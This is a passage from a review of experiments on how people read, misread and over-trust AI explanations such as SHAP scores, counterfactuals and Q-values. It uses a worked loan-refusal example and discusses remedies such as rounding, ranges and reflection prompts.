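The paper shows three of the figures in the last column only as a graph, so the approximate values are estimates from its regression coefficients. About four in five people thought the importance chart gave enough information to answer a question when it did not. Choosing among the three answers at random would have produced fewer errors. The lower scores in the middle column are also weak, because guessing between "true" and "false" would have scored 50%.

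Participants chose "cannot infer" for an estimated average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer to four. They chose it for an estimated 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could hardly tell when it was right. Some may have felt that a test required a definite answer. Others may have relied on general knowledge, since many people have heard that a high body mass index increases the risk of diabetes. That would be a mistake, because a model does not have to follow medical knowledge.

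Inaccurate explanations cannot account for these errors. The researchers deliberately used simple models that they could explain exactly.

Xuan and colleagues concluded that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to misread. Participants rated the importance chart and the decision surface as the easiest to understand, and these had the lowest scores in the last column. However, neither score differed significantly from that of the model architecture, which people found hard to understand and misread almost as often. The pattern therefore depends mostly on the counterfactual. The fairest comparison is between the counterfactual and the decision surface, because participants judged the same statement about both, that body mass index and glucose were the most influential features for this person. With the counterfactual, they recognised significantly more often that they could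 not infer this.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 72 for statements about what the explanations contained and 67 for statements about what they left out, a small drop given how much more often people were wrong about the latter. People who misread the importance chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits. More educated participants did better on both kinds of statement, but people who did well on the first kind were not reliably better at the second.

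### The illusion of understanding

In what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Early experiments found this illusion with everyday objects such as bicycles. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for it in people who used SHAP scores to understand a loan model.

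Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red entries raised the prediction, blue entries lowered it, and pointing at an entry displayed its Shapley value. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points, starting from an average of 32%. Participants could also load more requests or invent their own.

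Forty people took part by video with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they also thought they understood how much individual values counted and how features interacted.

| Stage | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating online |
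|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without scores | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to choose which of five ranges contained the model's prediction for a borrower, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The moderated group averaged 2.9 correct answers and the online group 2.7, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered the rating they gave after exploring the scores. The online group's average rating was then lower than before they had seen any scores.

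The clearest evidence of an illusion comes from the moderated group, where 48% lowered their rating of their own understanding after writing an explanation, before anyone had received a mark. Ratings given after a mark are weaker evidence, because a bad mark would probably lower anyone's opinion of their own understanding, and the output of a model made of 100 decision trees is difficult to predict. In the online group, only 25% lowered their rating after writing an explanation, and the change in the average was not significant. The online participants may have thought less carefully about the task, since they spent under four minutes exploring the scores, compared with almost ten for the moderated group.

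The study cannot show whether SHAP scores improved people's actual understanding, because no group took the test without seeing them. Common sense about borrowers might have been enough to do better than guessing. Many studies of explanations rely on people's ratings of their own understanding, and this study does show the danger of doing so. If Chromik and colleagues had stopped after the second stage, they would have concluded that SHAP scores significantly increased the online group's understanding.

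Six of the moderated participants described their thoughts as they worked. They often generalised from a few cases. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but overlooked the effect of another feature. Some assumed that a feature would always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not. They all realised that features interacted, but often misjudged how much this mattered.

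### Data scientists misread the charts too

Technical training does not prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists and other machine learning staff at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP charts, and six used charts from a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

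The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt about this. One noticed that 38 had the strongest effect and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding it made sense. Three noticed a problem with two features that recorded the same information about education. This duplication split the importance between the two features and made each seem less important.

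On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with access to a tutorial. Those shown GAM charts answered factual questions about them more accurately than those shown SHAP charts.

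About half of the survey participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared at the top. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not mention suspicions significantly more often or rate the model as significantly less ready for use. More experienced participants were less inclined to accept the rearranged charts. The survey may have made problems harder to spot, because participants saw the results of earlier data checks and could not run their own.

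These studies used different tasks, so they cannot show whether data scientists misread charts less often than other people. They do show that a short tutorial is not enough to prevent misreading, even among readers who know how models work.

### Common misreadings of the loan scores

Our loan applicant's scores were 35 for high debt, 25 for low income and 5 for the late payment. She could misread these scores, or a counterfactual based on the same model, in several ways.

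| Misreading | What she might conclude | What the loan model does |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage of the decision | Debt was 35% of the reason for the refusal | The 35 is in points. It makes up 54% of the 65 points between her and the reference applicant, and removing the debt alone would have reversed the decision |
| A rule that holds for everyone | Low income always adds 25 points | It adds 10 points for people without high debt and 40 for people with it, but never 25 |
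| Advice on what to change | A higher income would lower her score by 25, to 50, so the lender would still decline her | Her score would fall by 40, to 35, and she would get the loan |
| A judgment of the person | The lender thinks she is careless with money | The model has no information about her character, and high debt adds the same points whether it came from medical bills or from shopping |
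| A sign of what mattered most | Debt was the main reason, because she would have got the loan without it | She would also have got the loan without the low income |

The second misreading resembles the general rules that participants formed in the study by Chromik and colleagues. People can also make the opposite mistake and apply a global chart to one person. For example, they may see that late payment tops the lender's global chart and assume it was the main reason for this refusal.

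Xuan and colleagues found something similar to the third misreading when they asked about raising body mass index and insulin. Most participants thought they could work out the effect from an importance chart. Xuan and colleagues also observed the last misreading, with 61% of participants not recognising that a counterfactual does not show which features were most influential.

None of these studies directly tested whether people read scores as percentages of a decision. However, most of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed were confused about the values on the charts. One did not know what SHAP values were but assumed there was a good reason for the software to display them. Someone used to the fictional lending website, which gave its scores in percentage points, could easily misread a score of 35 from our lender.

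These experiments don't show whether people take scores as a judgment of themselves, because the participants were all reading about strangers and none had just been denied a loan. Someone who had might read the scores more carefully, or might be too upset to do so.

### Attempts to make the scores easier to understand

Researchers have tried adding written explanations, choosing more familiar features and guiding people through the software. Three recent studies of these aids mainly measured whether people liked the explanations or felt they understood them.

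#### Text written by a language model

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a plain-language explanation beside each SHAP chart. Their software sends the model the scores, the chart, descriptions of the features and the type of reader. Five people without medical training and two doctors tried it on predictions of liver disease.

The five lay readers rated how understandable the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating rose from 1.55 for charts alone to 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text tailored to the reader. The doctors preferred short explanations, and their ratings rose less, from 3.25 to 4.2. Nobody took a comprehension test. The lay readers' confidence that they had understood the model rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but in the loan experiment, this kind of confidence fell when people saw their test results.

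The text can also introduce errors. During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused a patient's prediction with the average prediction, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to its instructions. In their published example, the text describes a patient's high level of a liver enzyme as "possibly due to alcohol use". The SHAP score showed only that the enzyme level had raised the prediction, and the model had no data on drinking. A lender using similar software might judge an applicant by telling her that her debt was possibly due to overspending.

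#### More understandable features

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) changed which features the model used. They had people rate their understanding of each feature in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the top eight or nine. In the smoking data, choosing the more understandable features replaced two blood measurements with age and weight. Software then converted the SHAP scores into sentences.

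When 59 people rated the explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50, the average ratings differed by only 1.0 and 0.1 points, and neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they understood better. They picked the version with more understandable features 62% of the time for telephone customers and 67% for smokers. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that this measures subjective understanding and suggest that future studies test comprehension.

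The two sets of five features gave almost the same accuracy. Using so few features lowered accuracy on the smoking data, where both models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for smokers and for non-smokers) of about 75%, compared with 83% for a model with all 24 features. Familiar features may also encourage people to fill gaps with their own beliefs, because most people have ideas about weight and health but few have any about serum creatinine.

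#### Guided software

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that lets people train a model and generate explanations without programming. The participants were ten people new to machine learning and ten experts. All 20 completed the task of generating and analysing permutation importance scores, and 16 did so for KernelSHAP. These completion rates show that people could use the program, but not whether they drew the right conclusions from the charts.

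Participants also gave the explanations a median rating of 5 out of 5 for accuracy, although they could not have known from the charts alone whether the explanations were accurate. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, but with ten people in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

#### Aids that improved test results

Some earlier research did test comprehension. Xuan and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people understood a university admissions algorithm better when they could interact with it or see its inner workings. Seeing the inner workings did not make them feel they understood it better, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the improvement. Bove and colleagues found that giving people several counterfactuals improved their measured understanding and satisfaction. For the loan applicant, a second counterfactual,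 about her income, would correct the idea that debt alone was responsible.

Xuan and colleagues recommend stating what an explanation leaves out and adding other explanations to fill the gaps, but their experiment tested neither remedy. A lender could test them on its own letters by showing readers the three scores and the limit of 40, then asking whether a higher income alone would have changed the decision. The right answer is "cannot infer", and readers who answer "no" have probably subtracted 25 from 75. The lender could then add the two counterfactuals, which would make the right answer "yes", and ask a second group the same question to see whether the longer letter helped.

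## Do numbers win trust that their content does not justify?

People sometimes trust numbers more than their content justifies. In experiments, people have taken numbers they could not understand as a sign of intelligence, extra digits as a sign of confidence, and a meaningless equation as a sign of good research. But many of these effects are small, and people also disregard accurate numbers. Hardly any of the evidence concerns feature importance scores.

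An increase in trust is unjustified if the reader has learned nothing new. If a lender's letter gives a loan applicant's debt score as 35.00 instead of 35, she learns nothing more about the model and has no reason to trust the letter more. If the letter also gives the starting value and the limit of 40, she can check the sum, so some extra trust is reasonable.

### Three robots with identical behaviour

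Ehsan and colleagues posted a study of this problem in 2021 and its final version in 2024. Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped on another planet, waiting for a robot to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. All three made exactly the same moves and differed only in what they displayed:

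- The first gave reasons in ordinary language, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- The second named its action, as in "I will stand still".
- The third showed five numbers, such as 2.07117343 and −9.97611535, without any labels.

The numbers were Q-values, which come from a method called Q-learning. A Q-value estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes a certain action in a certain situation. The software keeps a table with one value for every combination of situation and action, and the robot always takes the action with the highest value. During training, the software corrects the table after each move with the standard rule

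new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward the robot has just received and s′ is the situation it is now in. The maximum is the highest value available from there. The settings α and γ control how fast the values change and how much later rewards count.

For example, suppose an entry is 2, the move brings no immediate reward and the best value in the next situation is 3. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the new entry is 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 2.7 − 2) = 2.35. The software overwrites the 2 without recording whether the value rose because of a boulder, the lava or the food, so a Q-value does not include the reason for an action. In one scene, the highest number was 2.07, the next highest was 1.33, and the robot stood still. A viewer who knew what the numbers were could tell that waiting had a slightly higher value than some other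 move, but not that boulders were in the way.

#### How the two groups ranked the robots

The participants were 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at an American university and 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education. The students had taken exams on the kind of learning the robots used. Everyone ranked the robots on five questions, without ties, and explained each ranking in writing.

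| Question | Students of AI | People without AI background | Odds ratio for the numerical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose explanations are understandable? | Reasons, then action, then numbers | Reasons and action level, numbers last | 8.8 |
| Who can do the task? | Reasons first, action and numbers level | Reasons and action level, numbers last | 2.1 |
| Who deserves a second chance? | Reasons first, action and numbers level | Reasons and action level, numbers last | 2.7 |
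| Who is intelligent? | Reasons, then numbers, then action | No clear order | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Who is friendly? | Reasons, then action, then numbers | Reasons, then action, then numbers | 2.3 (not significant) |

"Level" means that the difference was not statistically significant. The last column compares the students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher with the other group's odds. Across all five questions, the ratio was 2.15. At that ratio, if half of the people without AI background had ranked the robot first or second on a question, about 68% of the students would have done so. The people without AI background had about twice the students' odds of ranking the action-naming robot higher. The groups did not differ significantly on the robot that gave reasons.

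With both groups combined, the robot that gave reasons had 5.5 times the odds of a higher rank compared with the robot that named its action, which in turn had 2.66 times the odds of the numerical robot. The numerical robot therefore ranked lowest overall, except on intelligence, where the students ranked it above the robot that named its action, although they found the numerical robot harder to understand.

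#### Different reasons for the same faith

In their written answers, many students took the numbers as proof that an algorithm was at work. One student saw "mathematical calculations" in the numerical robot and no sign of decision-making in the robot that named its action, though both ran on the same algorithm. Students also expected the numbers to later help them find faults or predict the robot's next move, even when they could not yet interpret them. A small minority worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot took the action with the highest number. Even fewer recognised the numbers as estimates of reward, despite their exams.

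Some people without an AI background decided that the robot must be intelligent because they could not follow it. Others saw numbers as precise and words as vague or subjective. But people without an AI background mostly preferred the robot that named its action, because they could check that it was doing what it had announced. Ehsan and colleagues had not expected anyone to find these statements useful, since they gave no reasons.

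#### How much the robot study establishes

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers". The written answers support this for some participants, but the paper does not count how many gave each reason. The rankings are weaker support. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the numerical robot on intelligence, but they did differ in how they ranked the robot that only announced its actions. Ranks are relative, so the students may have placed the numerical robot second partly because they thought so little of the robot that only announced its actions.

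Some of the students' trust in the numbers was also reasonable. An engineer who had labelled Q-values from several runs could use them to find the situations in which the values were misleading, and could learn nothing comparable from "I will stand still". The students' mistake was to think that unlabelled numbers could give them this kind of information.

People preferred the robot that gave reasons, although its explanations were less faithful than the numerical display. Its sentences came from a language system trained to produce plausible, human-sounding accounts of behaviour, while the Q-values actually determined each move. If any robot in this study received more trust than its explanations justified, it may therefore have been the one that gave reasons.

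The results also do not transfer directly to a loan letter. "High debt: +35" has a label and, unlike a Q-value, is an importance score. The study measured impressions of robots that participants could not control, so it cannot show whether anyone would have followed the numerical robot's advice. One group was made up of students on a single course and the other of paid online workers, so they differed in more than AI training. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the same habits could explain why data scientists trust SHAP charts too readily, but this plausible explanation is untested.

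### Extra digits as a sign of confidence

Research on numbers in general is older and uses simpler tests. In 2014, Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer published two experiments on precise answers. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers read other people's answers to geography questions and judged how confident those people had been. The volunteers thought someone who answered "20.85 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "21 miles".

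The second experiment tested whether people also preferred precise advisers. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items using suggestions from an audience, some round, such as $60, and some precise, such as $63. When choosing which audience members would advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had given more precise figures.

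This preference has some basis when the numbers come from people. Someone who says "3,012" usually knows more than someone who says "about 3,000". Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates under uncertainty tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures. The number of figures also provided information that the estimators' confidence ratings did not.

In software, the number of digits doesn't show how certain a result is, because a program prints as many as its developer requests. The true value of the loan applicant's income score is 25, midway between the 10 and 40 points that different orders give. A program that estimates the score by sampling nine orders can't get exactly 25, because nine is odd. The closest it can come is 23.33 or 26.67, and its typical error is 5 points. An applicant who reads "26.67" would reasonably assume that someone had measured her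 score to a hundredth of a point.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* says precision can suggest expertise unless it seems unwarranted. Few people would be impressed by a forecast of a 20.37% chance of rain, for example. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments in which the impression a precise number made depended on the setting. A loan applicant has little experience with importance scores, so she may not notice when a score has more digits than its accuracy justifies.

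### Meaningless mathematics

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether mathematics impresses people even when it is meaningless. He asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to read two published abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about the job prospects of people with criminal records. He added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, although neither abstract mentioned such effects.

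| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| Everyone | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall advantage was small compared with the variation between individuals (standard deviation 21 points). Only the results in the last three rows were statistically significant. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research papers as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

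Eriksson's result seems to conflict with the robot study, in which the technically trained group was more drawn to the numbers. The results may differ because scientists could see that an equation about sequential effects had no place in a paper on food sharing, while the students had some reason to expect the Q-values to make sense eventually. The Q-values were part of the robots' algorithm and resembled material the students had just learned. Neither study assigned training at random, and Eriksson notes that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between his groups.

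An importance score is more like the Q-values than the nonsense equation, because a program calculated it from the model. A technically trained reader who checks only whether a chart of scores looks like a real SHAP chart will not notice a badly chosen baseline or a sample that was too small.

### Decisions that shift toward whatever has a number

Numbers can also influence a decision without making anyone trust the source more. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people chose between options with different strengths. In one, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and a more expensive one with a better rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the others saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars.

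When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of participants chose the better-rated hotel, compared with only 33.0% when the prices were numbers. The two versions were meant to convey the same facts, so the format alone should not have changed nearly a fifth of the choices. Participants did not always read the symbols as exactly the intended values, but the direction of these errors varied between experiments, so they probably cannot explain the pattern. Chang and colleagues found similar shifts in decisions about hiring, public works and real charitable donations.

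Chang and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to ease of comparison, since subtracting one number from another is simpler than weighing two descriptions. The effect weakened when they made the numbers harder to process. It was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but measured skill made no such difference. People did not seem to take a number as a hint about what matters. In a follow-up with restaurants, participants were about equally likely to call cost the more important factor whether cost was given as a number (72.4%) or travel time was (76.4%).

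A loan officer could face the same imbalance. Suppose our applicant attaches a letter explaining that her debt came from a single hospital stay and that she has a plan to repay it. The officer has to weigh the letter against "high debt: +35". If the findings carry over to lending, the officer will give the score more weight than if it too were in words, even without any particular faith in the model. This is an inference, because the experiments did not involve AI systems or importance scores.

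Numbers can also tempt people to calculate when the right answer requires no calculation, as *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) found in three studies with 3,193 people. An applicant who subtracts her income score from her total may be doing something similar.

### Evidence against a general faith in numbers

Numbers do not automatically win trust. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, found that people are often reluctant to follow a statistical model that gives them an exact forecast. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, participants forecast sports results, Covid-19 deaths or the answers to a survey. They then saw a model's or an adviser's best guess and could use it instead of their own, with a cash bonus for accuracy. In most of the studies that offered this choice, people kept their own forecast more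 than half the time, although the advice was usually better.

The studies mainly tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people less likely to follow advice. Some participants saw only the best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. Those who saw the interval followed the advice more often in 11 of the 12 studies. The increase was typically about 3 percentage points, and it was statistically significant in seven studies.

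This is good evidence that people do not simply favor advisers who sound certain. However, the studies did not compare precise guesses with round ones, because the best guess was the same with or without the interval. An interval also adds two numbers and a percentage to the advice, which could make the adviser seem more expert. Two results fit this explanation. In the survey study, 95% and 75% intervals raised the use of advice by the same amount, so the stated degree of uncertainty seemed to matter little. In one baseball study, the interval raised the use of advice from 31.1% to 35.4% even though the advice was random.

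The effect came mainly from people whose own forecast fell outside the interval.

| Advice | Own forecast | Used the advice, best guess only | Used the advice, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (baseball) | Inside the interval | 26.2% | 28.0% |
| Random (baseball) | Outside the interval | 45.8% | 58.8% |
| Survey answers, 95% interval | Inside the interval | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Survey answers, 95% interval | Outside the interval | 36.3% | 46.3% |

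Reconsidering a forecast that lies outside an interval is sensible if the interval is sound. It is a mistake if the advice is random, as in the baseball study, where participants' own forecasts were more accurate on average than the adviser's. In another study, Gaertig and Simmons gave some people good advice and others random advice. People followed the good advice more often, but the interval did not help them distinguish it from the random advice.

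Trusting numbers can be sensible when another person supplies them. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* presents evidence that experts tend to use numbers when they want to convey the truth and words when they want to sway an audience. It suggests that giving a false number may feel more like lying than using a vague phrase does. But this deterrent does not apply to a program that prints importance scores, and the lender that chose its baseline may have an interest in the result. Papenkordt and colleagues found, however, that verbal explanations encouraged more reliance on wrong advice than numerical ones did.

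### Experiments on the precision of an AI system's numbers

There is little direct evidence about AI. Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, report five studies in which consumers rated information from an AI system more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when it came in a precise format. They attribute this to greater trust. The finding extends older work on precise answers to the case of AI, but the setting was marketing, where a misplaced preference for a precise recommendation does the consumer little harm.

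Experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary only the number of digits in an AI system's output are hard to find. In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su compared "precise" and supportive chatbot advice in a study of 227 people, but "precise" meant structured, careful wording, such as a numbered list of steps. This wording had only a limited effect on whether people considered the chatbot competent and reliable.

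A suitable experiment would vary both the number of digits and the quality of the scores. Some readers would see 35 and others 34.87, and half of each group's scores would come from a careful calculation and half from a poor one. If the extra digits raised trust equally in good and poor scores, the increase would be unjustified. The experiment would also need to measure readers' decisions, because a reader may call a precise score more trustworthy and still ignore it.

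Feedback could make a large difference, as it did in Warren and colleagues' chatbot experiment, where confidence indicators affected only first impressions. A loan applicant never learns whether her debt score was correct, so a false impression of precision is more likely to last.

### Remedies

#### Rounding

Rounding removes digits that the calculation is not precise enough to justify. With 100 random orders, the typical error in the applicant's income score is 1.5 points. Rounding to the nearest whole number adds a typical error of about 0.3, and the two combine to √(1.5² + 0.3²), or about 1.53. The lender can therefore print 24 instead of 24.1 with almost no loss of accuracy.

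Rounded scores may not add up, which is a small drawback. Measured against the approved applicants, the starting value was 22.5 and the scores were 21.7, 28.3 and 2.5. With halves rounded up, the letter would show 23 + 22 + 28 + 3, which is 76 instead of 75. A note about rounding would prevent a complaint.

A more serious limit is that rounding deals only with calculation errors. Although the scores in the original example were already whole numbers, a reader still needs to know their baseline.

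#### Ranges

A range shows how much a number could vary by chance. If the lender's accuracy of 85% came from 100 past cases, its 95% range would be roughly 78% to 92%. For an income score of 25 based on 100 random orders, the range would be about 22 to 28. With only nine orders, the range would be 15 to 35, and a debt score of 35 would have a range of 25 to 45. The applicant could see from the overlap that the two reasons might be in the wrong order.

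The studies by Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a lender can print ranges without losing credibility. They also suggest that ranges do little to protect people from bad numbers, because adding an interval made random advice more persuasive. A range for sampling error also doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of baseline or method. A lender could print "between 10 and 40" to cover several definitions of income's importance, but the applicant would probably think the lender was unsure of a single true value, when in fact each definition gives its own exact figure.

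#### Prompts to reflect

Ehsan and colleagues propose interrupting quick judgments with prompts or short delays, and combining numbers with words so that each puts the other in context. In their example, a reader sees a sentence first and can expand it to show the Q-values behind it. They also suggest training people with deliberately faulty numbers. For readers who associate obscurity with intelligence, the training would include impressive-looking figures that are gibberish. They did not test these ideas, and they warn that constantly demanding careful thought makes a system less satisfying to use.

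Their most concrete suggestion concerns a loan officer in South Asia whose AI system was trained on North American data. If she knows about this mismatch, she has a reason to override the system when it rejects a wealthy farmer whose income comes from sources missing from the training data. A general reminder to be careful would not help her decide which rejections to question.

#### More weight for what has no number

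The applicant's letter about her hospital debt remains at a disadvantage even if the scores are rounded or shown as ranges, because it still has no number. Chicago Booth's *To sway someone's decision, use numbers* reports advice from Chang and colleagues for people who present choices like this, including doctors discussing treatment for terminal cancer. Life expectancy is easy to quantify and quality of life is not, so they recommend emphasising the size of whatever cannot be counted. A lender could ask its officers to record how much an applicant's own account changes the picture, for instance that the hospital debt was a one-off and is unlikely to recur, and display that note as prominently as the chart. The lender could also score the account, but someone would have to make up the number.

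## Do people decide better when they see the scores?

People often decide better when they see an AI system's prediction, but adding importance scores rarely improves their decisions further. In several experiments, explanations made people more confident or more likely to follow the system, even when it was wrong. Explanations have helped in a few tasks, mostly where people could check the reasoning themselves. Developers have also used scores to find faults in models, and they succeeded more often when they already suspected the fault.

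### An audit of fraud and credit reviews

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published an audit in which 37 people did 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each. Five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. The cases included real card payments, credit applications and maternal health records. Reviewers decided whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They saw either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley score, which differed in how the software filled in absent features. They also rated each explanation as clear or confusing.

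The results are odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without scores, a ratio of 1.19 would mean they were right about 83% of the time with scores, and a ratio of 0.76 would mean about 75%.

| What replaced an absent feature | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
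| Random values within a set range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from the whole population | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| The same, but with each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values from a changed case with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases with model scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the accuracy ratios differed reliably from 1, and the scores did not reliably speed up the reviews. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for the highest accuracy ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the audit's results are consistent with a modest benefit or harm from a particular kind of score.

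The confidence ratios compare each kind of score with no explanation, while the clarity ratios compare it with the average explanation. If half of the reviews without scores had ended in strong confidence, a confidence ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but one confidence ratio was only 1.02, and only three kinds of score are described in the results as substantially raising confidence. The clearest kind raised confidence much less than several others did.

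Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether standard technical measures predicted these ratings. The measures included deletion and insertion tests, stability under small changes to the input, and how far the scores were concentrated on a few features. None of them was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Reviewers were less confident when the scores were concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. So a lender that chose explanation software by its deletion test results would learn little about whether loan officers would find the scores clear.

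Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software and so has a commercial interest in how people judge explanations. The finding that no explanation improved accuracy does not obviously serve that interest. A bigger limitation is that only five participants were professional analysts. The paper also implies, but does not state, that reviewers in the control condition saw the model's risk score. If they did, the comparison separates the effect of the explanations from that of the prediction, but not the effect of the explanation scores from that of the reason codes shown with them.

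### Higher confidence and over-reliance

The audit describes its results as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Higher confidence without higher accuracy suggests this bias but does not prove it, because a reviewer could feel more confident about a decision she would have made anyway. Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and the audit does not report how often reviewers did that. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, lists over-reliance as an objective measure, separate from subjective ones such as trust.

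Reviewers were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was wrong. They may have relied on the wrong score, or cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people.

Unchanged accuracy does not rule out over-reliance either. Suppose a model advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
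|---|---|---|---|
| Without scores | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With scores | 75 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 80 |

The officer makes 80 correct decisions with or without the scores, but with them she accepts three-quarters of the wrong advice instead of half. Researchers can detect this only if they count decisions separately for right and wrong advice.

### Early experiments on explanations and decisions

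Much of the early research assumed that people who understood a model would use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by asking people to estimate property prices with a model's advice. They varied how many features the model used and whether people could see its workings, and measured whether people could predict its output, how far they departed from its advice and whether they noticed its mistakes. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, who review earlier work in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), report that the explanations did not improve accuracy and that there was some evidence they made it worse.

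Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict a model's output, as Chromik and colleagues did with their fictional lenders. But a loan officer who knew the loan formula could predict every risk score without knowing which applicants the formula was wrong about. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, call such tests proxy tasks because they stand in for the decisions people would really make.

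Buçinca and her co-authors compared a proxy task with real decisions about the fat content of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people saw photographs of meals and guessed whether a simulated AI would classify each one as above a certain fat level. In the other experiment, people judged the fat level themselves, with advice from the AI. Both experiments used two kinds of explanation, one showing similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised.

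In the proxy task, people trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. People making the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, yet they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. A designer who followed their preference would have chosen the explanation that was less useful for catching mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that proxy tasks mislead because they force people to study the explanation, while someone making an ordinary decision can glance at it or ignore it. Neither explanation used importance scores, but the objection applies to any test of scores that only asks people to predict the model.

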